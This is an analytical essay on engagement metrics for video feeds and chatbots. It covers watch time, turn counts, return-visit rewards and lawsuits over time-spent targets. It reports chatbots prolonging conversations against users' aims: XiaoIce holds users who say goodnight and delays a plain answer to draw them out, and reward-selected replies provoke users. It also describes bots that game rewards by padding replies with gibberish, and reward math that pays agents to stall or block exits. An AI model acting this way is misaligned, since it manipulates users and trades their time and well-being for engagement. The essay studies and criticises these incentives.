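A more careful method compares each video with others of similar length. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, D2Q, which groups videos by duration and trains a separate regression model for each group to estimate how its watch times are distributed. The two-minute view might then fall at the 30th percentile for ten-minute videos, and the 45-second view at the 75th percentile for short ones. A feed that ranks by percentile would place the short video higher. If the company converts the percentiles back into minutes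 before ranking, long videos regain at least some of their advantage.

Another approach, counterfactual watch time, treats the end of a video as a cut-off on watch time. Someone who finishes a 45-second video might have watched for three minutes if it had been longer, so the recorded time is only a lower limit on their interest. The method corrects for the cut-off based on the cost of watching. Zhao and colleagues object that it ignores replays, where watch time exceeds the length of the video, and that the correction may discard information about how watch times vary.

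Much of the recent work is about that variation. Suppose half the viewers of a one-minute video leave after two seconds and the rest finish it. The average watch time is 31 seconds, but nobody watched for about that long. Real data have a similar shape, with many quick skips near zero, clusters for partial views, completions and replays, and a long tail. The 2025 model by Zhao and colleagues therefore combines an exponential curve, which is highest at zero and fits the skips, with bell curves that can fit the other clusters. The hierarchical version from August 2026 builds on the same two kinds of curve. A company with the whole distribution could, for instance, rank videos by the chance that a viewer gets past the first few seconds instead of by average watch time.

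*Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) also uses a single prediction, but replaces YouTube's weighting trick with a Tweedie distribution. This distribution can put a large share of its probability at exactly zero and spread the rest continuously over positive values, so one model covers both the people who ignore a video and the people who watch it. The stated aim is to maximise revenue through viewing time, and the method increased both in an online A/B test.

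All of these methods make time spent easier to predict or fairer to compare, but they still count a minute of padding as much as a minute of good content.

### Adding up minutes in a chatbot

A chatbot has no video length to correct for, but its minutes are a stranger mixture. Each turn includes time in which the user types, waits for the reply and reads it:

$$\tau_t=\tau_t^{\text{type}}+\tau_t^{\text{wait}}+\tau_t^{\text{read}}$$

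Suppose someone spends ten turns talking to a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister. Each turn takes 30 seconds of typing, 10 of waiting and 20 of reading, so the session lasts ten minutes. The company then makes some changes:

| Version | Time per turn | Session of ten turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 60 seconds | 10 min |
| Replies arrive twice as fast | 55 seconds | 9 min 10 s |
| Replies are twice as long | 80 seconds | 13 min 20 s |

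A time term with a positive weight penalises the faster chatbot and rewards the wordier one, although the user may have got no more out of the longer replies. In an A/B test judged on session length, the speed improvement would look like an 8% loss of engagement.

Session length also depends on how the system decides that a session has ended. If the user stops for fifteen minutes to think about phoning their sister, a system that ends sessions after five minutes of inactivity records two short sessions, while one that waits thirty minutes records a single long session that includes the pause. If someone asks a coding assistant to fix a program and makes lunch while it works, nearly the whole session is waiting time.

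Typing time is probably the most informative part, because people seldom type for long by accident. But a user may type a lot because the conversation is going well or because they have to keep explaining what they meant. The signals that Meta and Chai described for their chatbots mostly record whether users do something, such as write another message, which avoids rewarding slow replies. OpenAI's remark that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked makes sense for the router question, but is less obviously right for someone who opened a companion app to talk.

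### Company targets for time spent

Companies can also set goals for their staff based on time spent, and lawsuits have made some of those goals public. The most revealing case so far was a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her depression. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal documents from YouTube and Meta that he had chosen to support her case.

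*YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that YouTube set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" in 2013. The goal was a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. YouTube had reported a little over four billion hours a month in 2012, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal required viewing to grow about sevenfold in four years.

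Defending the goal in court on February 23, Goodrow said that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). He agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube and pointed to its viewing timers and break reminders. His statement about time is hard to reconcile with what YouTube told creators in 2012 about optimising for longer sessions, but the company may well have changed since then, as Beaupré's comments about surveys suggest.

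In emails from 2014 and 2015, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent by double-digit percentages, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026). WYSU (2026), a public radio station, describes another Meta document with a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context.

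Most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But in a 2022 performance review, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) also reports "milestones" in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

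Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time. In court he said Meta used to have such goals, but that he had replaced them with "utility and value". He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, assuming that people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg replied that this could be true but that he didn't think it applied here. Both explanations predict more time spent, so it is not possible to tell from time spent which one is right.

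The 46-minute milestone could also be a forecast rather than a target anyone had to hit. That distinction may matter less in practice than it did in court, because time spent can still influence which version a company launches. However, these reports don't include the weight of time spent in Instagram's ranker, and the most explicit targets are about a decade old.

On March 25, the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta's lawyers had blamed a turbulent home life, and YouTube had argued that it is not a social media platform. The judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyers had concentrated on design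 features such as autoplay, so the jury did not rule on whether a company may set targets for time spent.

The trial revealed less about TikTok, which, like Snap, settled with KGM before it began. In August New Jersey was still asking a judge to make TikTok hand over detailed engagement data. Law360's *NJ Says TikTok Is Withholding Key Child Usage Data* reports that the state accused the company of contradicting itself about whether the data exist. In September TikTok settled with Alabama for at least $100 million, just before a trial there. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use.

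In August Meta settled most of its largest case, agreeing to pay about $17 billion to end a federal trial in Oakland over claims by US states that it had hidden or ignored harms to children. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* puts the number of states at 29, while *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026) puts it at 47. On October 30, during jury selection, Meta also settled with a plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. As of November, the first federal test trial brought by school districts, against Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok, had not begun.

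## The turn term: conversation length in chatbots

Unlike session length, turn count doesn't reward slow or wordy replies. The original, faster and wordier versions of the ten-turn chat about the quarrel all score ten. Slow replies may even lower the score, because some people give up waiting. Irvine and colleagues report that conversations got 3% shorter when Chai delayed its chatbots' replies by one second, and 6% shorter when it delayed them by two.

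A turn count is a flawed measure of engagement because it gives a bored user's "OK" the same weight as a long message from someone absorbed in the conversation.

### XiaoIce and conversation-turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion chatbot on apps such as WeChat. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) give its objective as expected conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. They treat chat as a decision process with two levels. At each turn, a top-level policy picks a skill, such as general chat, music chat or ticket booking, and the skill then picks the reply. The user's response supplies the reward. If each turn earns a reward of 1 and rewards are not discounted, the total reward for a session equals its number of turns.

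Microsoft did not train the whole system on this reward. Engineers wrote many of the skills by hand, set some to start on a keyword, and used A/B tests to decide what to keep, looking mainly at CPS and the number of active users. But the team did use users' follow-ups to train at least one skill, commenting on photos. It automatically rated example comments by how often users had responded to them. Shown a photo of someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, XiaoIce offers to help hold it instead of naming the tower. Image comments doubled expected CPS in conversations that contained images, probably because people enjoyed them.

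XiaoIce's average CPS rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 9 for conversations between people, from their own user study, and 14.6 for the latest chatbots on Amazon's Alexa. A conversation between friends ends when either of them has to go, but XiaoIce is always available, so its higher average doesn't show that it was better company than a person.

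### Does averaging over months catch the tricks?

A chatbot can prolong a conversation with bland replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" Zhou and colleagues respond that they average CPS over millions of users and typically one to six months. They argue that such replies might lengthen a conversation, but few people would want to talk to the bot again, so CPS and the number of active users would both eventually fall.

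They are probably right about active users, but CPS need not fall. It is an average over the sessions that take place, and someone who quits has no further sessions to lower it. Suppose 100 people each have ten sessions of ten turns with a good chatbot over three months. CPS is 10, and the total is 10,000 turns. A second chatbot stretches every session to 14 turns with bland questions, and 80 of the 100 people quit after their first session, while the other 20 still have ten sessions each. CPS rises to 14, but the total falls to 3,920 turns. A longer averaging period would help only if the people who stayed began to have shorter sessions.

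The count of active users would catch this, and XiaoIce's own figures show how differently the two metrics can behave:

| Version | Launched | Average CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

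CPS stayed flat from the fourth version to the sixth while the number of users more than quadrupled. It stayed flat partly because Microsoft was adding skills meant to finish a task quickly, which lowers CPS.

The test of XiaoIce's empathy module, which tracks the user's mood and sets the tone of the reply, offers a more direct comparison. On the social network Weibo, the module made no significant difference to CPS, but active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for a control group, so some of the growth may have had other causes. Still, a team that looked only at CPS might have dropped the module, which Zhou and colleagues call the most important feature of the sixth version. The user count is also imperfect because they count all subscribed users as active, and people can lose interest without unsubscribing.

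Averaging over months also fails to catch tricks that don't annoy people enough to make them leave. XiaoIce's topic manager changes the subject when the user's messages turn bland ("OK", "I see", "go on"), and in a month-long test it raised the CPS of ordinary chat by 0.5. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the topic manager with a conversation in which a user complains of boredom and a little later says they are going to bed. XiaoIce tells them to go ahead, but adds that it will be seeing its favourite singer in its dreams. The user asks about the singer, XiaoIce offers a song, and the conversation runs for at least eight more turns. This is milder than what later companion apps do to resist goodbyes, and the user said the song was touching. But a month of such conversations would raise average CPS whether or not the user later regretted them.

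The longest recorded text conversation with XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the team set a 30-minute timeout on each session, and XiaoIce can suggest going to bed when someone tries to start a long chat at 2 a.m. These limits are separate from the metric, conversation-turns per session (CPS), which counts every turn as a gain even though the designers evidently thought some turns did more harm than good.

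### Dividing the credit among replies

To train a chatbot on conversation length, an algorithm needs to know how much credit each reply deserves. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, took conversation length from the XiaoIce work as a sign of quality and turned it into a reward for each utterance. In a conversation of *N* utterances, utterance *n* receives

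$$c(n,N)=\gamma^{N-n}N$$

The factor *N* increases the reward for longer conversations, and the factor $\gamma^{N-n}$ reduces the credit for earlier utterances. With γ = 0.9, the first utterance of a five-utterance conversation gets 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28.

As the conversation grows, *N* rises but $\gamma^{N-n}$ falls. One more utterance changes the credit by a factor of

$$\frac{c(n,N+1)}{c(n,N)}=\gamma\,\frac{N+1}{N}$$

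This is above 1 only while *N* is less than γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. The first utterance's credit therefore rises until the conversation has nine utterances, stays the same at ten, and then falls. For comparison, the last column below gives an ordinary discounted sum, where every utterance earns 1.

| Utterances in the conversation | Credit for the first utterance | Ordinary discounted sum |
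|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 4.10 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 6.13 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 8.78 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 9.95 |

An opening line that leads to fifty utterances gets less credit than one that leads to two. Later utterances have a similar problem, because the factor above doesn't depend on *n*. The twentieth utterance gets 18.9 if the conversation stops at 21 utterances, but only 10.5 if it continues to 30. The formula gives the most credit to replies just before the end of a long conversation, which seems backwards if the aim is to learn what keeps people talking.

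Q-learning, the training method, weakens this effect because it also counts later utterances' rewards when valuing an earlier one. If it discounts once per utterance with the same γ, the first utterance's credit still peaks, but later, at about 19 or 20 utterances. The γ of 0.9 is only an illustration. Jaques and colleagues list a training discount of 0.5, at which the first utterance's credit is already falling by the third utterance.

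The formula probably did little damage in their experiments, since conversation length had the smallest of seven weights in the total reward, at about 12%. The other parts rewarded the bot for asking questions, staying on topic, and for drawing laughter, long messages or cheerful language from the user. The researchers trained the bots on 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots, then paid 90 testers to chat with the new bots and rate them. A bot trained only on conversation length scored 13.57 out of 35 across five qualities, including fluency and empathy. A bot trained only to elicit positive sentiment scored 15.40, though the margins of error overlap.

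The choice of training method mattered more. Bots trained with plain Q-learning asked a question in every message and padded each message to the maximum length, often with gibberish such as "where did you say to me?" The team's preferred method added a penalty for straying from the language of the original model, and bots trained this way stayed fairly fluent and became more polite and cheerful.

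Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, checked about thirty possible rewards against users' upvotes and downvotes. Conversation length was no higher for upvoted replies, so the team left it out of the reward. This is only weak evidence against rewarding length, because users voted on single replies, not whole conversations.

### Chai's test of length against retention

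Chai used a simpler label. A reply scores 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not, so the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure. This is almost the reverse of the formula above, which gives late replies the most credit. In a stricter version of the label, a reply succeeds only if the user sends at least two more messages. This worked better, but requiring four or eight messages brought no further gain. (The preprint still has an "X%" where the size of the improvement should be.)

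Many of these labels must be wrong, because people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as their bus arriving. But these interruptions follow good and bad replies alike, so with millions of examples a model can still learn which replies tend to end a conversation. Chai trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to predict the label from the recent conversation, then used the predictions to pick the best of four candidate replies to each message (best-of-N selection, with N = 4).

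Raising N to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but generating replies took four times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with about 5 points for a tenfold larger reward model.

Irvine and colleagues tested whether longer conversations brought people back. They assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none, and followed them for thirty days. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing "retry" for another, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the changes relative to the group with no reward model.

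| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, so the two goals don't conflict outright on Chai. But the model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The 12.6-point gap between the first two models is about twice their combined uncertainty, so it is probably real, while the 5.6-point gap between the second and third could easily be chance.

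The 30% gain in retention therefore went with conversations 16.8% longer, not 70% longer as the paper's abstract implies.

It isn't clear why training on retries improved retention so much. The retry rate fell slightly more under the model trained on continuation, so fewer bad replies don't easily explain it. Perhaps training on continuation rewards replies that irritate the user into answering, whereas training on retries penalizes at least some of them.

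Chai's experiments with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies helps keep users talking. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. A model that predicted whether it would get all four lengthened them by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What kind of reply gets an answer

Irvine and colleagues did not examine how the selected replies differed from the rest. Pang, Roller and colleagues did in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot and users' responses to them. For each of several signals, they trained a classifier to predict the signal and used it to pick the best of 20 candidate replies.

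Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary BlenderBot. The language model GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for faults, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the win margin is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Win margin | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
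|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| User answers in 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| User answers with joy, in 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Selecting for any answer at all made the replies more controversial, and the crowdworkers judged them no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies may provoke people into writing back. A feed that counts an angry comment as engagement has the same weakness. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies, and the crowdworkers preferred the result.

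The percentages all fall on multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per signal. If so, the rise from 17% to 24.5% is only 15 extra controversial replies, which is borderline for statistical significance. The fall to 8.5% is less likely to be due to chance.

The signal based on long user answers had the best win margin, so a user's effort seems to indicate something about quality, but the signal also made replies more unfriendly. A twenty-word answer can be a story about the user's day or a complaint about the chatbot.

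Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the conversation, but could not train a classifier that worked. A single chatbot reply probably has little influence on whether a chat lasts five turns or fifty. A system trained this way therefore learns to get the user's next message, a narrower goal than a long conversation.

These results are compatible with Chai's, which covered what users did afterwards but not what the selected replies were like. Pang and colleagues studied the replies but didn't test the new versions on users, so they couldn't tell whether people would have come back. The audiences also differ, since someone who talks to a fictional villain on Chai may well want an unfriendly answer.

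### Long chats and repeat visits on Zo

Microsoft ran Zo, XiaoIce's North American sibling, from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 Zo users. Users in the top tenth for average session length tended to have fewer sessions, and those in the top tenth for number of sessions tended to have shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if people then come back less, but note that a correlation is not enough to answer the question.

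Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because extreme averages are more common among people with few sessions. A person who used Zo once, for 100 exchanges, averages 100 exchanges per session, while someone with twenty sessions needs 2,000 exchanges in total to match that. The group with the longest average sessions would therefore contain many one-time users even if long chats had no effect on whether people came back.

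The researchers also had panels of judges read the logs and classify users by their main reason for talking to Zo. The groups don't show a simple trade-off between long sessions and frequent ones:

| Main reason for using Zo | Share of interested users | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Games and other skills | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 |
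| Friendship | 5.1% | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Girlfriend role-play | 2.1% | 10.2 | 40.4 |

People who treated Zo as a friend or girlfriend had more and longer sessions. Many of those who treated it as a friend seemed to be young people who complained of rejection and bullying, and some reacted badly when Zo answered them negatively. Zo may have comforted them or replaced help they needed from someone else, and high engagement is consistent with either.

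Trolls had slightly longer sessions with Microsoft's chatbot Zo than people who came for conversation. Many were trying to get Zo to write something offensive that would embarrass Microsoft. Another group mostly swore at Zo, and often kept swearing after it had temporarily stopped answering them. Selecting chatbots by turn count rewards all of these exchanges, so a version that was more fun to provoke could win an A/B test.

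### When fewer turns mean success

Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, give the number of turns they expect from different systems:

| System | Expected turns per session |
|---|---:|
| Web search | 1 |
| Personal assistant | 1–3 |
| Customer service, travel planning and similar tasks | 3–7 |
| Social chatbot | 10 or more |

They count a search engine as having failed if it doesn't find the right page in one step, but they approve of XiaoIce prolonging a conversation. In one example, a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce could answer immediately, but it first replies with something else to draw the user out, gives the time later, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. A positive turn weight rewards this behaviour in a companion, where it might be charming, and also in an assistant, where it would be infuriating.

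A negative turn weight suits a task assistant but would be a terrible objective on its own, because the quickest way to end a conversation is to be useless in the first reply. The reward also needs a bonus for finishing the task:

$$R=Bs-cN$$

Here *s* is 1 if the user got what they came for and 0 otherwise, *B* is the bonus, *c* is the penalty for each turn and *N* is the number of turns.

Suppose the reward for success is *B* = 10, the penalty per turn is *c* = 1, and a user asks for a flight to San José, which could mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. An assistant that guesses is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it asks which city the user means, it needs two turns but is right 95% of the time, so its expected reward is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. A one-turn question is worth asking whenever it raises the chance of success by more than *c*/*B*, here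 10 percentage points. With *c* = 5, guessing would score 0 and asking −0.5, so the assistant would learn to guess.

In practice, *s* is hard to know. Someone who leaves after one reply may have found the answer or given up, and the log looks the same in both cases unless the assistant can check, for example, whether a booking went through.

No single turn weight suits a general-purpose chatbot, because the same person may ask how to reset a router and then want to talk about their sister. Zhou and colleagues kept CPS as the objective for XiaoIce and accepted that task skills would lower it in the short run, because they expected users to trust a useful companion more and talk with it more later. On Zo, people who came mainly for skills had few, short sessions, which doesn't support that expectation. But some of them only wanted Zo to roll dice for a game and might never have wanted a companion.

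*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each reply will affect the rest of the conversation, so it doesn't have to choose whether to reward or penalize extra turns. During training, a second language model simulates the user to continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward combines task success with another model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for the amount of text. A short clarifying question adds a turn but little text, and may save the user from reading a long draft of the wrong thing. In a study with 201 people, the method cut the time they spent by 10.4% and raised their satisfaction by 17.6%. Its weakness is that it relies on a simulated user, and a reply that works on a language model may still bore or annoy a person.

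## Adding the terms up over time: discounting, exits and return visits

CollabLLM looks only a few turns ahead. Feed designers often care about longer-term outcomes, such as how the rest of the session goes and whether the user comes back next week, so they need one reward that covers all of these.

### FeedRec's three-part reward

JD.com, a Chinese online shop, shows products in an endless feed. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe FeedRec, which they trained on the shop's logs with this reward:

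$$r_t = 1.0\,m^c_t + 0.005\,m^d_t + 0.005\,\frac{\beta}{v^r}$$

Here $m^c_t$ is the number of clicks at step *t*, $m^d_t$ is the number of items the user scans (browsing depth), $v^r$ is the time between two visits, and β is a scaling constant. FeedRec maximises the discounted sum of these rewards with γ = 0.9.

The reward gives one click the same weight as 200 scanned items. The average visit in the logs had 2.04 clicks and 13.34 scanned items, so clicks contributed 2.04 points and browsing depth only 0.07. Zou and colleagues also tried larger weights on depth and on coming back. They estimated that users then browsed more and came back sooner, but clicked less.

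The last term gives more weight to people who already visit often. Shortening the gap between visits from two days to one adds β/2 to the term, which is 45 times the β/90 added by shortening it from ten days to nine.

Zou and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the three terms:

| What the reward contained | Clicks per session | Items browsed | Days between visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
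| Clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Browsing depth | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| Time between visits | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| All three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

The version rewarded only for clicks was estimated to get the fewest clicks, perhaps because people who stay longer have more chances to click. The estimates come from two days of old logs, reweighted to resemble what each version would have shown, and no customer used these versions. The estimates look unreliable, since the average gap for one rival method was estimated at 18.3 days, although the longest gap in the data was 17.

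### Kuaishou's reward for a shorter gap

Kuaishou has trained its live feed on the time between a user's visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called RLUR. Each time the app requests six more videos, eight models predict what the user would do with each candidate, and RLUR chooses the weights for combining those predictions. X's engineers set such weights by hand.

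The main objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i-1}T_i$$

$T_i$ is the time from the last request of session *i* to the first request of the next session. RLUR discounts by γ = 0.95 from one session to the next but doesn't discount within a session. If it also discounted by 0.95 from each request to the next, $T_i$ would count for only about 14% of its length in the value of the first request of a 40-request session.

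A gap therefore counts the same after a five-minute session as after a two-hour one, so this part of the objective rewards quick returns but not longer sessions. If the user who closed the app at 12:40 a.m. wakes at 3 a.m. and opens it again, the gap is 2 hours 20 minutes, which scores better than if they had slept until 8 a.m.

Cai and colleagues also added an immediate reward at every request, equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so a like counts as much as one second of viewing. They reasoned that these signals correlate with coming back sooner, but the added reward means the system also rewards time spent. *ResAct* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022), another project with Kuaishou staff, includes both aims from the start, defining long-term engagement as long sessions with short gaps between them.

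In a live test against an older method of tuning the weights, RLUR's advantage took about 100 days to level off. By then people opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues say that even 0.01% is statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale.

### Why a positive reward pays for preventing exits

Suppose every step earns a reward *c*, and after each step the user leaves with probability *h*, the exit probability. The first step always happens, the second happens with probability 1 − *h*, the third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. With discounting, the expected total is

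$$V=c+\gamma(1-h)c+\gamma^2(1-h)^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

If *c* is positive, *V* rises whenever *h* falls. A policy can therefore raise its score by making people less likely to leave, without making any step better.

It can even raise its score by making every step worse. Suppose policy A earns 1 per step and loses 10% of its users at each step, while policy B earns only 0.8 but loses 5%. With γ = 0.99, A scores 1/(1 − 0.891) = 9.17 and B scores 0.8/(1 − 0.9405) = 13.45. The ranking depends on γ:

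| γ | Policy A (*c* = 1, *h* = 0.10) | Policy B (*c* = 0.8, *h* = 0.05) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.52 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 13.45 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 16.00 |

The scores are equal when 1 − 0.95γ = 0.8(1 − 0.9γ), which gives γ = 0.2/0.23, or about 0.87. Above that, B scores higher. For the same users and content, the ranking therefore depends on how far ahead the designers choose to look. With γ = 0.99, halving the exit probability from 10% to 5% would raise the score even if the reward per step fell to 0.55.

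B isn't necessarily the wrong choice. Its users stay for 20 steps on average instead of 10, and if *c* measures how much they enjoy each one, they may well get more out of the evening. The trouble is that the formula gives the same credit however the policy lowers *h*. The next video might look promising, or a chatbot might have held back half of its answer. (A long horizon can also make it worthwhile to change users' tastes, if that makes them easier to keep later.)

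The discount factor can represent exits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets it as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. That is 50 minutes if a step is a 30-second video, and over three months if a step is a day. But *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that this interpretation may be inaccurate when the ending depends on the system's actions. In a feed, the ending usually does depend on them, so *h* needs its own symbol.

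Alibaba, another Chinese shopping company, has planned its recommendations to account for the chance that a user quits. In *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained one model to predict whether a user would click on a product and another to predict whether the user would then quit. Their planner chose the sequence of products with the highest expected total clicks. In an offline evaluation of 50-step plans, its click rate was 26%, compared with 37% for always showing the product most likely to get a click. But people browsed 5.3 times as long and made 3.8 times as many clicks in total.

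The live result was milder, with total clicks rising by 7.6% over a week and browsing length by 5.9%, so the click rate rose slightly instead of falling. The formula allows a policy to trade quality for length, but with real users and products that trade may be possible only to a small extent, or not at all.

### Rewards after the exit, below zero or only at the end

The calculation above assumes zero reward after the user leaves. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that algorithms for learning from demonstrations often implicitly make the same assumption. If rewards are positive before an episode ends, agents then learn to avoid ending it. The researchers had the algorithm learn a reward for the time after the end as well.

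For a feed, suppose the user's time is worth *b* per step once they have closed the app. The gain from using the feed, compared with having left already, is

$$\frac{c-b}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

Preventing exits is now worthwhile only if *c* is greater than *b*. With *b* = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, policy A gains more than policy B (2.75 against 1.68). But the company has no record of *b*, which for a person who meant to be asleep by eleven is the value of the sleep.

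Positive rewards can also give an agent a reason to delay finishing a task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an agent that is one step from the end. It can finish now and earn *R*, or waste this step and then earn *R* on every second step forever, which is worth γ*R*/(1 − γ²). Stalling earns more if the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and designers usually set it close to 1.

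A chatbot's user may leave at each step with probability *h*, so the threshold applies to γ(1 − *h*). With γ = 0.99, stalling still yields more reward unless *h* is at least 38%.

If every reward is negative, the incentive reverses, as with a negative turn weight on its own. With *c* = −1 and γ = 0.99, raising *h* from 0.05 to 0.10 improves the total from −16.81 to −9.17. In experiments by Jena and colleagues, agents with only negative rewards failed to learn tasks that could end in failure as well as success. In one task, an agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed.

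A reward that can be positive or negative avoids both problems, provided it turns negative when continuing is bad for the user. If each video earned +1 before eleven o'clock and −1 afterwards, the best policy would let the session end at eleven. A reward that gives minutes or turns a fixed positive weight can't turn negative, because neither count is ever below zero.

Designers can also give the reward only at the end, for instance when an assistant has solved the user's problem. If every conversation had the same length, discounting would shrink all the final rewards by the same factor and wouldn't affect which policy is best. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that discounting favours finishing sooner when a conversation can end early.

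Suppose one assistant solves 90% of problems in one turn, and another solves 95% in five turns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they score 0.90 and 0.95 × 0.9⁴ = 0.62. With γ = 0.99, they score 0.90 and 0.91, and with γ = 1 only the success rate matters. Here a longer horizon favours the assistant that solves more problems, and neither assistant gains anything by keeping the user once the problem is solved.

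### Why dense signals replace late ones

Giving the reward at the end slows learning, because of the same credit-assignment problem that makes well-being hard to train on. If someone watches a hundred videos and comes back the next evening, the system gets a single number for all hundred of its choices about what to show.

Cai and colleagues found three difficulties with using return time as a reward signal. Outside events affect when people come back, heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, and return times are known only hours or days later. Their method, RLUR, divides the time between visits by its predicted length and trains separate policies for heavy and light users. It also caps this ratio at three, which limits the penalty for a very long absence, such as a month.

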